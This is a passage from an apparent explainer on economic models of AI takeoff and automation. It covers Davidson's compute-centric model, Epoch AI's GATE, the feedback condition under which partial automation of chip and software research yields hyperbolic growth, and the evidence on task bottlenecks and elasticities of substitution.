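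Davidson uses a simpler calculation to show how AI's help shortens takeoff. Let x be the share of tasks that AI cannot yet do, and suppose that without AI's help x would fall from 1 to 0 at a constant speed in one unit of time. With its help, the speed is 1/x, so it doubles when half the tasks are left. Takeoff starts when x is 0.8. The rest takes 0.8 units of time without help and 0.8²/2, or 0.32, with it, so AI makes takeoff 2.5 times as fast. The full model gives a similar ratio. In his best-guess case, takeoff lasts about twelve years without AI's help and about five with it.

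The median across 10,000 simulations is shorter still, at about three years. One reason is that research may be easier to automate than other work, so AI may already be doing much of it when takeoff starts. Another is that Davidson discards and redraws simulations that combine a low requirement with a wide gap, because they would imply that AI can already do a noticeable part of the economy's work. This reduces the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000.

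The feedback also makes the arrival date less sensitive to the training requirement. The table compares Cotra's method with Davidson's best-guess scenarios. Cotra's dates are for transformative AI, which Davidson assumes needs a tenth of the compute.

| Requirement for all tasks, FLOP | Gap between 20 and 100 per cent of tasks | Cotra's method | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 1,000-fold | 2043 | 2038 |
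| 10^36 | 10,000-fold | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 1,000,000-fold | 2062 | 2050 |

In Davidson's model, raising the compute requirement a thousandfold delays full automation by only six years, partly because the gap widens as well. For any given requirement, a wider gap slows takeoff but brings full automation sooner, because AI starts to help with research earlier.

### A worked example with recent growth rates

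Effective compute has recently grown much faster than it does in Davidson's model. For software, *GATE* cites three estimates, published between 2020 and 2024, of how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. That requirement halves every 16 or 9 months in two studies of image recognition, and about every 8 months in a study of language models. These rates correspond to yearly gains of 1.7, 2.5 and 2.8 times, so a round figure of three is slightly above the range.

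The growth in the size of training runs is harder to express as a single rate. Davidson's 2023 report mentions a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP by September 2025 is about 170 times higher, which would be 5.5-fold growth a year if the two were three years apart.

Suppose the requirement is 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and the largest training run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP in September 2025. If software efficiency triples each year, three years of gains make that run equivalent to one 27 times as large, or 1.35 × 10^28 FLOP, with 2022 algorithms. The requirement is still 74 million times larger. If compute also grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and reaches the requirement in 6.7 years, in 2032.

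The choice of base year for software makes little difference to the predicted date. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* uses 2022, while Davidson's summary uses 2020. Two more years of software gains would bring the date forward by about ten months.

The growth rates matter much more. The next table repeats the calculation with slower rates from Davidson's assumptions. Compute grows 1.6-fold a year if total spending and FLOP per dollar each double every three years. Software efficiency grows 1.3-fold a year if it doubles every two and a half years.

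| Yearly growth of compute | Yearly growth of software efficiency | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 6.7 | 2032 |
| 5-fold | 1.3-fold | 10.9 | 2036 |
| 1.6-fold | 3-fold | 11.6 | 2037 |
| 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 27.8 | 2053 |

The calculation includes no help from AI in research. It may still be too optimistic, because fivefold growth in compute would be hard to sustain until 2032. The last training run would need about 2.4 × 10^31 FLOP of actual computing. If chips start at the price in GATE and improve at the model's initial rate, enough chips to do this in a year would cost nearly $4 trillion. The chips would last about three years, but even if the run bore only a third of their cost, that would exceed 1 per cent of present world output. Moving data between so many chips is another obstacle. GATE cites an estimate that this could severely limit training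 runs somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP.

### Why Davidson's median is 2043

The median date for full automation in Davidson's simulations is 2043, eleven years later than in the worked example, although the median requirement is about the same. Slow growth in software and spending accounts for the difference.

Davidson deliberately chose a slow rate for software. In most measurements he knew of, efficiency doubled every one to two years, but those measurements came from particular tasks, and he followed Cotra in assuming slower progress towards AI that can do everything. One reason for this caution, according to Epoch AI, is that researchers can become more efficient at a test such as image recognition by using tricks that help with nothing else. Davidson estimates that a faster rate would bring full automation two to five years closer.

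The assumptions about spending have proved less accurate. In the simulations, investment speeds up only at wake-up, which has a median date of 2036. Davidson put AI investment at tens of billions of dollars a year when he wrote, while *GATE* puts spending on compute in 2024 at about $200 billion. Spending has therefore sped up long before the model's median date, which is a reason to expect full automation earlier than 2043 if the training requirement is right.

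The median date would be even later if the model did not include help from AI. The model also assumes that developers can make up for a smaller training run by giving the AI more time to think, which brings full automation about five years closer in the best-guess case. When Davidson repeated the simulations with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP, the median date moved to 2034. Assuming either recent growth rates or a lower requirement can bring the date forward by about a decade, but only the growth rates can be measured today.

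### How GATE turns investment into compute

*GATE* calculates investment instead of assuming how fast it grows. It has three linked modules. The AI development module calculates how much effective compute a given investment provides. The automation module determines which tasks AI can do and how many AI workers there are, and the macroeconomic module calculates output. Part of that output funds further investment in AI.

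In the first module, money can go into chips, chip research or software research. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, but better chip designs improve only new chips. About 30 per cent of computing capacity wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Progress in chip design and software slows as each approaches a ceiling. For software, the default ceiling is 10,000 times the efficiency of 2025, and progress falls to half its underlying rate by the time efficiency reaches 100 times the 2025 level. Adding this ceiling to the worked example would delay full automation by about a year.

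Returns to research are lower in Epoch AI's model than in Davidson's, because Epoch AI assumes that a 1 per cent rise in spending buys only 0.35 per cent more research labour. With the default values, a 1 per cent rise in spending eventually raises software efficiency by about 0.44 per cent and hardware efficiency by about 1.8 per cent.

Buying chips quickly also costs more than buying them slowly, because chip factories take around two years to build and depend on specialised suppliers. GATE represents this with an adjustment cost. If x is the capacity added in a year as a fraction of existing capacity, the default values multiply the normal price by

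((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8x

Adding 10 per cent to the stock of chips costs about a third more per chip than normal. Adding 50 per cent costs 3.75 times the normal price per chip, and adding 100 per cent costs ten times.

Epoch AI chose these values by judgement, and they look too steep for the recent past. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Nvidia's chips has recently doubled about every ten months, and at that pace the formula gives a price more than ten times the normal one. The formula may fit better once AI chips take up most of the semiconductor industry's capacity and their production can no longer expand by taking capacity from other products.

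### Training AI or running it

An economy can use its compute to train a more capable AI or to run more copies of the one it has.

*GATE* also allows some exchange between the two uses. An AI that thinks for longer can do harder tasks, as if it had received more training:

capability = training compute × (extra running compute)^(1/m)

The value of m is between one and two. If m is two, using 100 times as much compute to run an AI has the same effect as using ten times as much to train it. Extra compute for running the AI can replace training compute only over a limited range, so the hardest tasks always need a larger training run.

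The automation module uses Davidson's idea of a gap. Below a certain capability level, AI does only the tasks it does today. Above that level, the automation share (f) rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase, until it reaches 100 per cent at the training requirement. If the requirement is 10^36 FLOP and the gap is a factor of 10,000, each tenfold increase above 10^32 FLOP would automate another quarter of the tasks that people did at the start.

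For each automated task, the number of AI workers equals the compute assigned to it divided by the compute that one AI worker needs. The macroeconomic module combines AI and human work across all tasks and adds capital and, optionally, a fixed factor such as land. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so the tasks that people still do limit output until automation is complete. Users can choose whether people who lose a task to AI move to the remaining tasks at once or never work again, though real labour markets lie somewhere between the two.

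### A planner who knows the future

In *GATE*, a single imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, chip research and software research, and divides compute between training and running AI. The planner aims to maximize the total value of consumption over time, with future consumption counting for less. A computer searches for the best plan, which typically covers 160 years, by gradually adjusting all the yearly choices until no further change improves the plan.

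The planner knows from the start how much compute full automation will take and what it will be worth. If the benefits are large, investing is worthwhile long before AI can do much. Davidson's investors lack this foresight and respond only at wake-up.

Real investors have less reason to spend than the planner. They don't know whether AI will ever do all tasks, and a company that pays for research gets only part of the benefit, because others learn from it. Epoch AI acknowledges that the standard version may therefore be substantially biased towards fast progress, and offers two optional corrections. One makes the planner underestimate the returns to research. The other makes the planner uncertain whether automation will stop before it reaches all tasks, and this uncertainty shrinks only as AI improves. But real companies may also invest more than the planner, since competing companies can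 spend more than is good for the economy as a whole. GATE doesn't model competition between companies, so it can't be used to determine which effect is larger.

### What GATE leaves out

*GATE* has no limit on training data, which could make its predicted automation too fast, especially for physical work, where data are expensive to collect. It treats physical and mental tasks alike, although AI has progressed more slowly on physical ones. Its list of tasks is fixed, so people cannot move into new kinds of work as they have after earlier waves of automation. The model also does not include electricity supply as a separate constraint.

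The model's largest omission is technological progress outside AI. It assumes that other technology never improves, so AI cannot speed up research in medicine, materials or manufacturing. Epoch AI says this may instead make the estimates of economic impact too low. Davidson's model has a similar omission, since its AI speeds up research on chips and software but not research in general.

Epoch AI left general research out of GATE partly for mathematical reasons. Including it would often produce hyperbolic growth, and a planner cannot compare plans whose consumption grows without limit. Without general research, growth in GATE can still be explosive as machines and AI workers are added, but the growth rate tends to level off after full automation.

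## How much research must be automated before growth runs away?

Growth could become hyperbolic long before AI did all human work, provided that AI did some of the research. In a working paper published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research in May 2026, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculated that, with their preferred parameter values, AI would have to do 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector of the economy for this to happen. Unlike GATE, their model lets AI speed up research of every kind, not only research on chips and software.

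An earlier model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019), which the same four economists summarise in a column for World Commerce Review, reduced the problem to one equation. It describes a machine whose rate of improvement depends on how capable it already is. One number determines whether the machine's progress fades towards zero or becomes hyperbolic. Davidson and colleagues replace that number with a sum of terms, each of which researchers can try to measure.

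### Two feedback loops

The model divides the economy into four sectors: the production of goods and services, research on AI software, research on chips, and general research, which covers all other technology. In each sector, AI does a share f of the tasks that people used to do, and f can differ between sectors.

The two feedback loops resemble those in Davidson's 2023 model. In the technological loop, AI workers improve software and chips, and these improvements increase the number of AI workers.

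The other loop is economic. AI workers raise output by producing things and by speeding up general research. Part of the extra output buys more chips, which run more AI workers.

A feedback loop accelerates only if each doubling takes less time than the one before. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives world population as an example. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million in the first century, then 660 years to double again, and 140 to double a third time.

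### What one round of feedback adds

The condition for hyperbolic growth comes from tracing a small increase in AI workers through both loops. Suppose every sector gets 1 per cent more of them.

In production, AI does a share fY of the work, and labour's exponent in the production function is 1 − α, so output rises by fY × (1 − α) per cent at first. Higher output pays for more ordinary machines, which raise output again, and once capital has caught up the total rise is fY per cent. If the economy spends a constant share of its output on chips, it can then buy fY per cent more of them.

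In general research, the extra AI workers raise research input by fA per cent, which in the long run raises technology by fA × rA per cent. Ordinary capital magnifies this gain too, so output and spending on chips rise by fA × rA/(1 − α) per cent.

Software efficiency rises by fS × rS per cent, and computing per dollar rises by fH × rH per cent. Each gain increases the number of AI workers in the same proportion.

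The original 1 per cent has now led to a further increase, whose size in per cent is the sum of the four terms. Growth is hyperbolic if

fY + fS × rS + fH × rH + fA × rA/(1 − α) > 1

because each round of feedback is then larger than the last. The column in World Commerce Review puts the condition in terms of money: every dollar spent on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

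Davidson and colleagues set rS at about 1, rH at 5, rA at 0.32 and labour's share of income, which equals 1 − α, at 0.6. If AI does 10 per cent of the tasks everywhere, the four terms are 0.10, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.05. They add up to 0.75, so each round is three quarters the size of the one before and the rounds die out. If AI does 15 per cent, the sum is 1.13 and each round is larger than the one before.

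### Thirteen per cent, or a hundred

The same values give very different thresholds depending on where the automation happens.

| Where AI does the tasks | Share needed for hyperbolic growth, per cent |
|---|---|
| All four sectors | 13 |
| Software and chip research only | 17 |
| Chip research only | 20 |
| Software research only | about 100 |
| Production and general research only | 65 |

The low figures come almost entirely from chips. When AI does an equal share of the tasks in all four sectors, chip research supplies two thirds of the total feedback. According to the model, hyperbolic growth could start if AI did a fifth of the research in this one small industry and no other work.

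According to the column, automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of goods. In the condition above, that ratio is five. The ratio between chip research and general research is 9.4, which is close to the column's figure.

The last row of the table gives the threshold without either of the terms for computing technology. It is closer to what readers of the older growth literature would expect, since that work usually treats AI as ordinary capital that can do more kinds of work. Whether hyperbolic growth requires automating most of the economy's tasks or about an eighth of them therefore depends on whether chips and software keep responding to research as they have in the past.

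The model's definition of automation is also demanding. Davidson and colleagues assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, so each group of tasks keeps a constant share of total costs. If AI did 13 per cent of the work in production, payments for that work would come to 13 per cent of labour's 60 per cent share of output, or about 8 per cent of output. Spending on compute in 2024, which GATE puts at about $200 billion, was roughly 0.2 per cent of world output. It has grown quickly since, but by far less than the fortyfold increase needed to reach 8 per cent. If an office's staff use AI to draft an eighth of their documents, the office has therefore not necessarily reached 13 per cent automation in the model's sense. The thresholds for research are easier to reach, because so few people work in software and chip research.

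### Growth just below the threshold

Partial automation raises growth even when the sum is below one. If the human workforce and the number of human researchers grow at the same rate in every sector, the condition implies that

growth with automation = growth without it × (1 − f)/(1 − 7.53 × f)

where f is the share of tasks that AI does in all four sectors and 7.53 is the sum of the four terms under full automation. The next table applies this to an economy that would otherwise grow by 3 per cent a year.

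| Share of tasks AI does, per cent | Long-run growth, per cent a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 31 |
| 13 | about 250 |

Growth in this example becomes explosive at about 12 per cent automation, slightly before it becomes hyperbolic. The first 5 percentage points of automation add little and the last few add a great deal. The column makes the same point with a fuller calibration, in which 8 per cent automation doubles the growth rate. (In the simplified formula, doubling it takes about 7 per cent.)

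The economy would eventually settle at these growth rates. Technology takes a long time to respond fully to more research, so an economy that reached 12 per cent automation would not start growing by 31 per cent a year at once. The steepness of the curve also makes growth difficult to predict. An error of two percentage points in measuring automation changes the growth estimate little at 3 per cent automation, but near 12 per cent it could shift the estimate between 11 and 31 per cent a year.

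### Returns to general research

The value of 0.32 for general research comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They divided the growth rate of American productivity by the growth rate of research input, measured as research spending divided by researchers' wages. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports that repeating the calculation with other statistical methods gave a median of 0.25.

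The difference hardly affects the main result. With rA at 0.25, the threshold for automation in all sectors is 13.5 per cent instead of 13.3. The difference matters more if chips and software contribute nothing, because the threshold then rises from 65 to 71 per cent.

Both numbers are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives the correct r only if both quantities have grown steadily long enough for their relationship to become constant. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this a rough estimate and explain why the inputs and outputs of research are hard to measure.

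Economists measure productivity growth as a residual, the part of economic growth left after they account for capital and labour. If they attribute more of a country's growth to better education or to a better allocation of resources between firms, less is left to attribute to research, and r falls.

Measuring research input is just as hard. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of artificial light, which has a good historical series. They gave up because the relevant research ranged from electric generators to light-emitting diodes and they could not decide what to count. They published estimates only for cases with usable data, and these may not be typical.

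A more basic difficulty is that it is often impossible to tell from the data whether research matters at all. Erdil and colleagues compared the research equation with a version in which research input has no effect (λ equals zero). In many practical cases, no measure of research input made the equation fit the record significantly better than that version. An estimate of r therefore often depends heavily on the assumption that the equation is right, though few people would take these results to mean that research is useless.

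### Returns to chip research

The value of 5 for chips has the most influence on the thresholds. It agrees with the figure in Davidson's 2023 model. GATE's 1.8 is much lower only because Epoch AI applies a discount for spending that does not add research labour. Removing the discount by dividing 1.8 by 0.35 gives about 5. The discount may not apply to AI researchers, whose number can grow with the supply of chips.

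Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give another reason to adjust the 5. It reflects all the inputs to chip research, including laboratories and equipment. If human thinking accounts for 60 per cent of those inputs, the return to thinking alone is about 3.

They then argue that cheaper computing lets developers train better AI workers as well as run more of them, which might double the figure to about 6. They reduce it to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made, and accept a further, unspecified reduction because experts believe current chip technology is approaching physical limits.

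The table shows what different values of rH do to the thresholds when everything else stays the same.

| Returns to chip research | Threshold in all sectors, per cent | Threshold in chip research alone, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 20 |
| 4 | 15 | 25 |
| 3 | 18 | 33 |
| 1 | 28 | 100 |

Even a large reduction leaves the first threshold below a third. The case for hyperbolic growth from chip research alone is much more fragile, because it depends on a single trend that has lasted about 60 years and that experts doubt will continue. The adjustment for better training is also a judgement, because nobody has measured how much more research a larger AI model does in a chip company.

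### Returns to software research

For software, the best data come from Stockfish, a chess engine whose developers measure how much each change improves its play. Erdil and colleagues converted those improvements into computing time, so that if a new version plays as well as the old one with half the computing, software efficiency has doubled. They measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

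The estimated r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. An r of 1 is just over one standard error higher, so the estimate does not rule out increasing returns. If the error is normally distributed, the chance that the true r exceeds 1 is about one in eight.

Work on chess engines differs from AI research because Stockfish has one narrow purpose and a test takes far less computing than training a large language model. The record also contains a jump in 2020, when the developers added a neural network (the kind of program behind modern AI), and a single jump of this size can affect the estimate. But most kinds of software have no comparable record. For computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years and a count of the people who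 had published on the subject.

The median estimates for these four fields are all above 1. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill quote 1.4 for computer vision, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of constraints), and 3.5 for solvers of logical problems. None of the four estimates is statistically significantly different from 1, and Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess estimate.

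Some of the figures also measure the wrong kind of progress for the feedback loop. The loop requires software that lets a chip run more AI workers, but the computer vision figure measures how much computing it takes to train a system, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how many examples a system needs.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, extended the method to language models. They used counts of published papers as the research input and got central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.8 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and the estimate for language models was the highest.

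Counting only papers about language misses a lot of the research behind language models. For example, these models rely on residual connections, which let information skip some of a network's layers, and that idea owes much to work on computer vision. Counting all AI papers would include this work, but also many papers that contributed nothing to language models.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried another measure, the staff and computing power of OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency tripled each year. They give compute two thirds of the weight, so research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. The ratio of software efficiency's continuous growth rate to that of research input is then about 0.96, just below the threshold instead of well above it.

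This measure leaves out what OpenAI learned from researchers elsewhere. The number of those researchers and their computing power probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the growth of research input and raise r. The calculation also assumes that software has improved at a constant rate, although AI models that reason at length before answering may have sped up that improvement.

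The estimates support the rS of about 1 that Davidson and colleagues use for software, but they cannot establish whether the true value is above or below 1. This uncertainty makes little difference to their 13 per cent threshold, which is 13.6 per cent if rS is 0.83 and 12 per cent if rS is 1.8. It matters far more for the claim that software research could accelerate on its own.

### Could software research accelerate by itself?

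If AI does all software research and nothing else in the economy changes, the condition for runaway growth reduces to rS > 1. With an rS of 0.83, even complete automation would not be enough. With an rS of 1.2, the threshold is 83 per cent of research tasks, and at 1.8 it is 56 per cent.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) estimate that r for software is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill explain that this estimate counts gains in what AI can do as well as gains in efficiency, which raises it significantly, and allows for the limited computing available for experiments, which lowers it.

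The first of these adjustments is disputable. Research might benefit greatly if each AI researcher were more intelligent, not just cheaper to run. But Ho and Whitfill note that intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than effective compute. If intelligence is the right measure of progress, the same research effort has produced less progress, and r is lower.

How fast software improves depends on both r and λ, the gain from doing more research at the same time. Suppose λ is 0.6, AI does all software research with a constant stock of chips, and software efficiency is tripling each year when this begins. The research equation then gives the following times.

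| Returns to software research | Years until software is 1,000 times as efficient | Years until the singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 500 | never |
| 0.83 | 9.9 | never |
| 1 | 6.3 | never |
| 1.2 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| 3.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Davidson and Houlden's range therefore includes both near-stagnation and a singularity within about two years. Near the middle of the range, hyperbolic and slowing growth differ less. With returns (r) of 0.83, software still becomes a thousand times as efficient within a decade, though it improves a little more slowly each year. A forecaster who only asked whether r exceeds 1 would miss that progress below that threshold could still be very fast.

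The equation probably exaggerates the highest growth rates. It sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so unlimited researchers would produce unlimited progress immediately. In reality, they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill mention a version by Trammell in which the current quality of the software limits how much extra researchers can add, though its values are even harder to estimate. They also calculate that a fixed supply of computing power for experiments could reduce the effective returns to about a third, which would put all their estimates below 1.

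Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give a probability of about 50 per cent that the software loop alone would accelerate, 65 per cent for research on chips, and 80 per cent for the production of chips by robots. They assume in each case that AI does all the work and that nobody tries to slow it down.

The returns from the different loops add up, as the terms do in the condition for hyperbolic growth. Software and chip research together can therefore accelerate even if neither would alone. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the probability of acceleration at 75 per cent for these two loops and 90 per cent for all three.

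If the three loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate on its own would be 96.5 per cent. The 90 per cent figure is lower because the same fact could weaken several loops at once. For example, if extra intelligence does little for research, the software and chip loops are both weaker. All five probabilities are rough judgements from a self-described rough research note, and they give the chance of acceleration, not of growth above 30 per cent.

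### The six-year singularity

In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in the other sectors, and the singularity comes within six years.

The four terms in this case sum to 1.33, of which software contributes 1.00. If returns to software research were less than 0.67, the total would be below 1 and there would be no singularity. The chess estimate of 0.83 is high enough, but some values in the lower half of Davidson and Houlden's range are too low.

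The short time also reflects how fast AI is already improving. The simulation uses recent trends, and the column in World Commerce Review cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. Software efficiency is also tripling each year, so effective compute grows about tenfold a year. An economy that entered the feedback loop at this speed would reach any given level much sooner than one starting from ordinary growth.

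Such rapid growth in compute takes a lot of money. The simulations involve investment of 41 and 25 per cent of output, which Davidson and colleagues call unrealistic. An appendix to their paper gives a slower calibration. The condition for hyperbolic growth doesn't depend on these investment rates, as long as they stay constant, but the singularity date does. The six-year estimate is therefore much weaker evidence than the 13 per cent threshold, which depends on the assumptions about chips.

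At 10 per cent automation, below the threshold, output in the simulation doubles every year. This growth is explosive but not hyperbolic, so there is no singularity. It is also much faster than the 11 per cent a year that the long-run formula gives for the same share of tasks, probably because the formula starts from human inputs that grow slowly and equally in all sectors, whereas the simulation starts from the recent pace of AI progress. A forecast for this century needs to consider both results, because a temporary surge could raise output enormously before growth settled at its long-run rate.

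At 15 and 20 per cent automation, both above the threshold, the simulation does reach a singularity. The paper's text and the caption of the relevant figure disagree about which date goes with which level of automation. The caption gives the earlier date to 20 per cent, which is the logical order because more automation brings the singularity sooner.

When the feedback is only slightly above the threshold, many decades may pass before output becomes infinite, according to the column. In the software example, lowering the returns from 1.2 to 1.05 lengthens the wait for the singularity from 9 years to 32.

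All of these thresholds assume that abundant AI work can make up for a shortage of human work. With an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, a thousand times as much AI work on a fifth of the tasks in chip research raises total research input fourfold, and a million times as much raises it sixteenfold, with no upper limit. If the tasks that people still do are bottlenecks, each additional AI worker eventually adds less and growth slows. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still be hyperbolic despite such bottlenecks, but only if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough.

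## How much do tasks that stay human hold growth back?

The 13 per cent threshold and the others calculated with it assume an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, so tasks that stay human never become bottlenecks. If the elasticity is below one, tasks complement one another, and growth depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining human tasks.

### The ceiling on output

Suppose an economy has many equally important tasks. Machines do a share f of them, and people spread themselves evenly over the rest. If the elasticity of substitution σ (sigma) is below one and the supply of machine labour is unlimited, then

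effective labour = human labour / (1 − f)^(1/(1 − σ))

Effective labour is the number of workers who could produce as much without machines. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, unlimited machines multiply effective labour by 1 divided by the square of the share of tasks left to humans. The multiplier is 4 if machines do half the tasks, 100 if they do 90 per cent and 10,000 if they do 99 per cent.

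The hundredfold gain is the product of two tenfold gains. Imagine 100 people spread evenly over ten tasks. When machines take over nine of the tasks, all 100 people move to the tenth, which raises output tenfold because that task now gets ten times as much labour. Output rises by another factor of ten because the unlimited supply from the nine automated tasks partly makes up for the shortage of the tenth. At an elasticity of zero, that supply would not help and output would rise only tenfold.

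The ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity, as the next table shows. The entries are multiples of human labour.

| Share of tasks machines do, per cent | Elasticity 0.2 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 4 | 16 |
| 90 | 18 | 27 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 99 | 316 | 720 | 10,000 | 100 million |

Tasks that stay human put a ceiling on output only if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. The ceiling rules out hyperbolic growth but not explosive growth. If it were 10,000 times current output, for example, output could grow by 30 per cent a year for 35 years. But getting near a high ceiling takes a huge amount of machine labour. With 99 per cent of tasks automated and an elasticity of 0.5, machines would have to supply about 10,000 times as much labour as people for output to reach half the ceiling.

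### Steady automation and steady growth

The 2019 model by Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this reasoning to AI. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds on the model and describes its main features. The model takes the rate of automation as given and holds the productivity of people and machines at each task constant. As automation proceeds, people work on fewer tasks, so each gets more labour, while machines are spread over more tasks, so each gets less capital. Bottlenecks may therefore restrain growth, although it could still become explosive if AI did all production and all research.

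Under the ceiling formula, continuous automation can produce constant growth. If machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, the ceiling rises by about x/(1 − σ) a year. With x at 1.7 per cent and an elasticity σ of 0.3, that is 2.4 per cent a year, close to the growth of output per person in rich countries since 1900. On this view, electricity and computers only kept the share of human tasks falling at its usual rate, so growth did not speed up.

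The shares of income going to workers and to owners of capital can also stay stable while this happens. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu showed in 2024 that automation raises capital's share, better machines lower it by making machine work cheaper, and the two effects can cancel out.

### Do tasks really complement one another?

In William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), whether a singularity occurs depends on how easily information and computing can replace conventional inputs. If they were good substitutes, firms would respond to cheaper computers by buying so many more that computers took a growing share of all income. Nordhaus looked for signs of this in economic statistics, such as a rising share of income going to capital, and concluded that a singularity was not near.

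Jones and Tonetti apply a similar test to American businesses. Computers' share of income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, although a chip now holds some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The price of computing fell faster than firms' use of it grew, as one would expect with an elasticity below one. Computers also took over new tasks in those years, which on its own would have raised their share, and this strengthens the evidence for a low elasticity. The evidence is less informative about machines that can learn almost any task, because nearly all of it comes from machines without that ability.

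Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3 in their March 2026 draft, based on studies of substitution between capital and labour. One study that pools earlier estimates supports a value of 0.3, and two recent papers give values between 0.4 and 0.7. When machines get cheaper, firms also give them tasks that people used to do, so capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. The elasticity between tasks should therefore be lower than these estimates.

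Other modellers chose higher elasticities. The default in *GATE* is about 0.6. Davidson's 2023 model allows an eightfold rise in research output when AI does half the tasks, which implies an elasticity of two thirds. When AI does 90 per cent of tasks, the ceiling is 27 times human labour with Jones and Tonetti's value, about 300 times with *GATE*'s and 1,000 times with Davidson's.

### What unlimited software would be worth

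In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes about bottlenecks, which he calls "weak links." He points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Computers calculate very quickly, but people still have to decide what to calculate.

Jones applied the same idea to software in a talk in May 2026. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, so an unlimited supply of it would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. The calculation uses a variant of the ceiling formula,

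new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of total spending that goes to the tasks that become free. The exponent is smaller than before because nobody moves to other work. The gain equals the 2 per cent share only at an elasticity of one half. At 0.3, the value in the March draft, it is less than 1 per cent.

| Tasks that become free and unlimited | Gain at 0.2 | Gain at 0.3 | Gain at 0.5 | Gain at 0.75 |
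|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2 per cent of GDP) | 0.5 per cent | 0.9 per cent | 2 per cent | 6 per cent |
| A third of GDP | 11 per cent | 19 per cent | 50 per cent | 238 per cent |
| Half of GDP | 19 per cent | 35 per cent | 100 per cent | 700 per cent |

Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work earns half of all labour income, so they count all of it as a third of GDP. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports a version in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19 per cent. That result fits an elasticity of 0.2, while at 0.5 the same change would double GDP.

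Each of these is a one-off gain. A 50 per cent gain spread over ten years would add about 4 percentage points to annual growth.

The software calculation is correct for what it measures, but it assumes that software will only ever do the tasks it does today. Jones and Tonetti state this assumption in slides from January 2026, along with a second one, that free software does nothing for research. If software took over bookkeeping, engineering design and medical diagnosis, the tasks it could make nearly free would account for much more than 2 per cent of the economy. The calculation therefore shows how little is gained from doing today's software tasks perfectly, but doesn't show how much AI will add to growth.

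### How much past growth came from automation?

Allowing for new tasks requires knowing how quickly machines have taken them over and how much this has contributed to growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate both quantities for American private business from 1950 to 2023 and for five industries. Their paper is preliminary, and the figures below come from the March draft unless a later source is named.

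In their model, a firm uses a machine for a task as soon as it costs less than a person. At the moment of the switch the two cost the same, so switching by itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine improves faster than the person would have done. Productivity growth is then

baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's)

The baseline, which covers people's own improvement and all other sources of productivity, was at most −0.1 per cent a year for private business. Capital received 35 per cent of income, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Together these give growth of 1.2 per cent a year (−0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6), all of it from machines improving faster than people.

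Jones and Tonetti calculate that private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth if those machines had been limited to the tasks they did in 1950. The work still done by hand would have held output back, and the machines' share of costs would have fallen almost to zero. If automation had stopped in 1987, car manufacturing would have lost 57 per cent of its productivity growth, retail trade 50 per cent and computer manufacturing 20 per cent.

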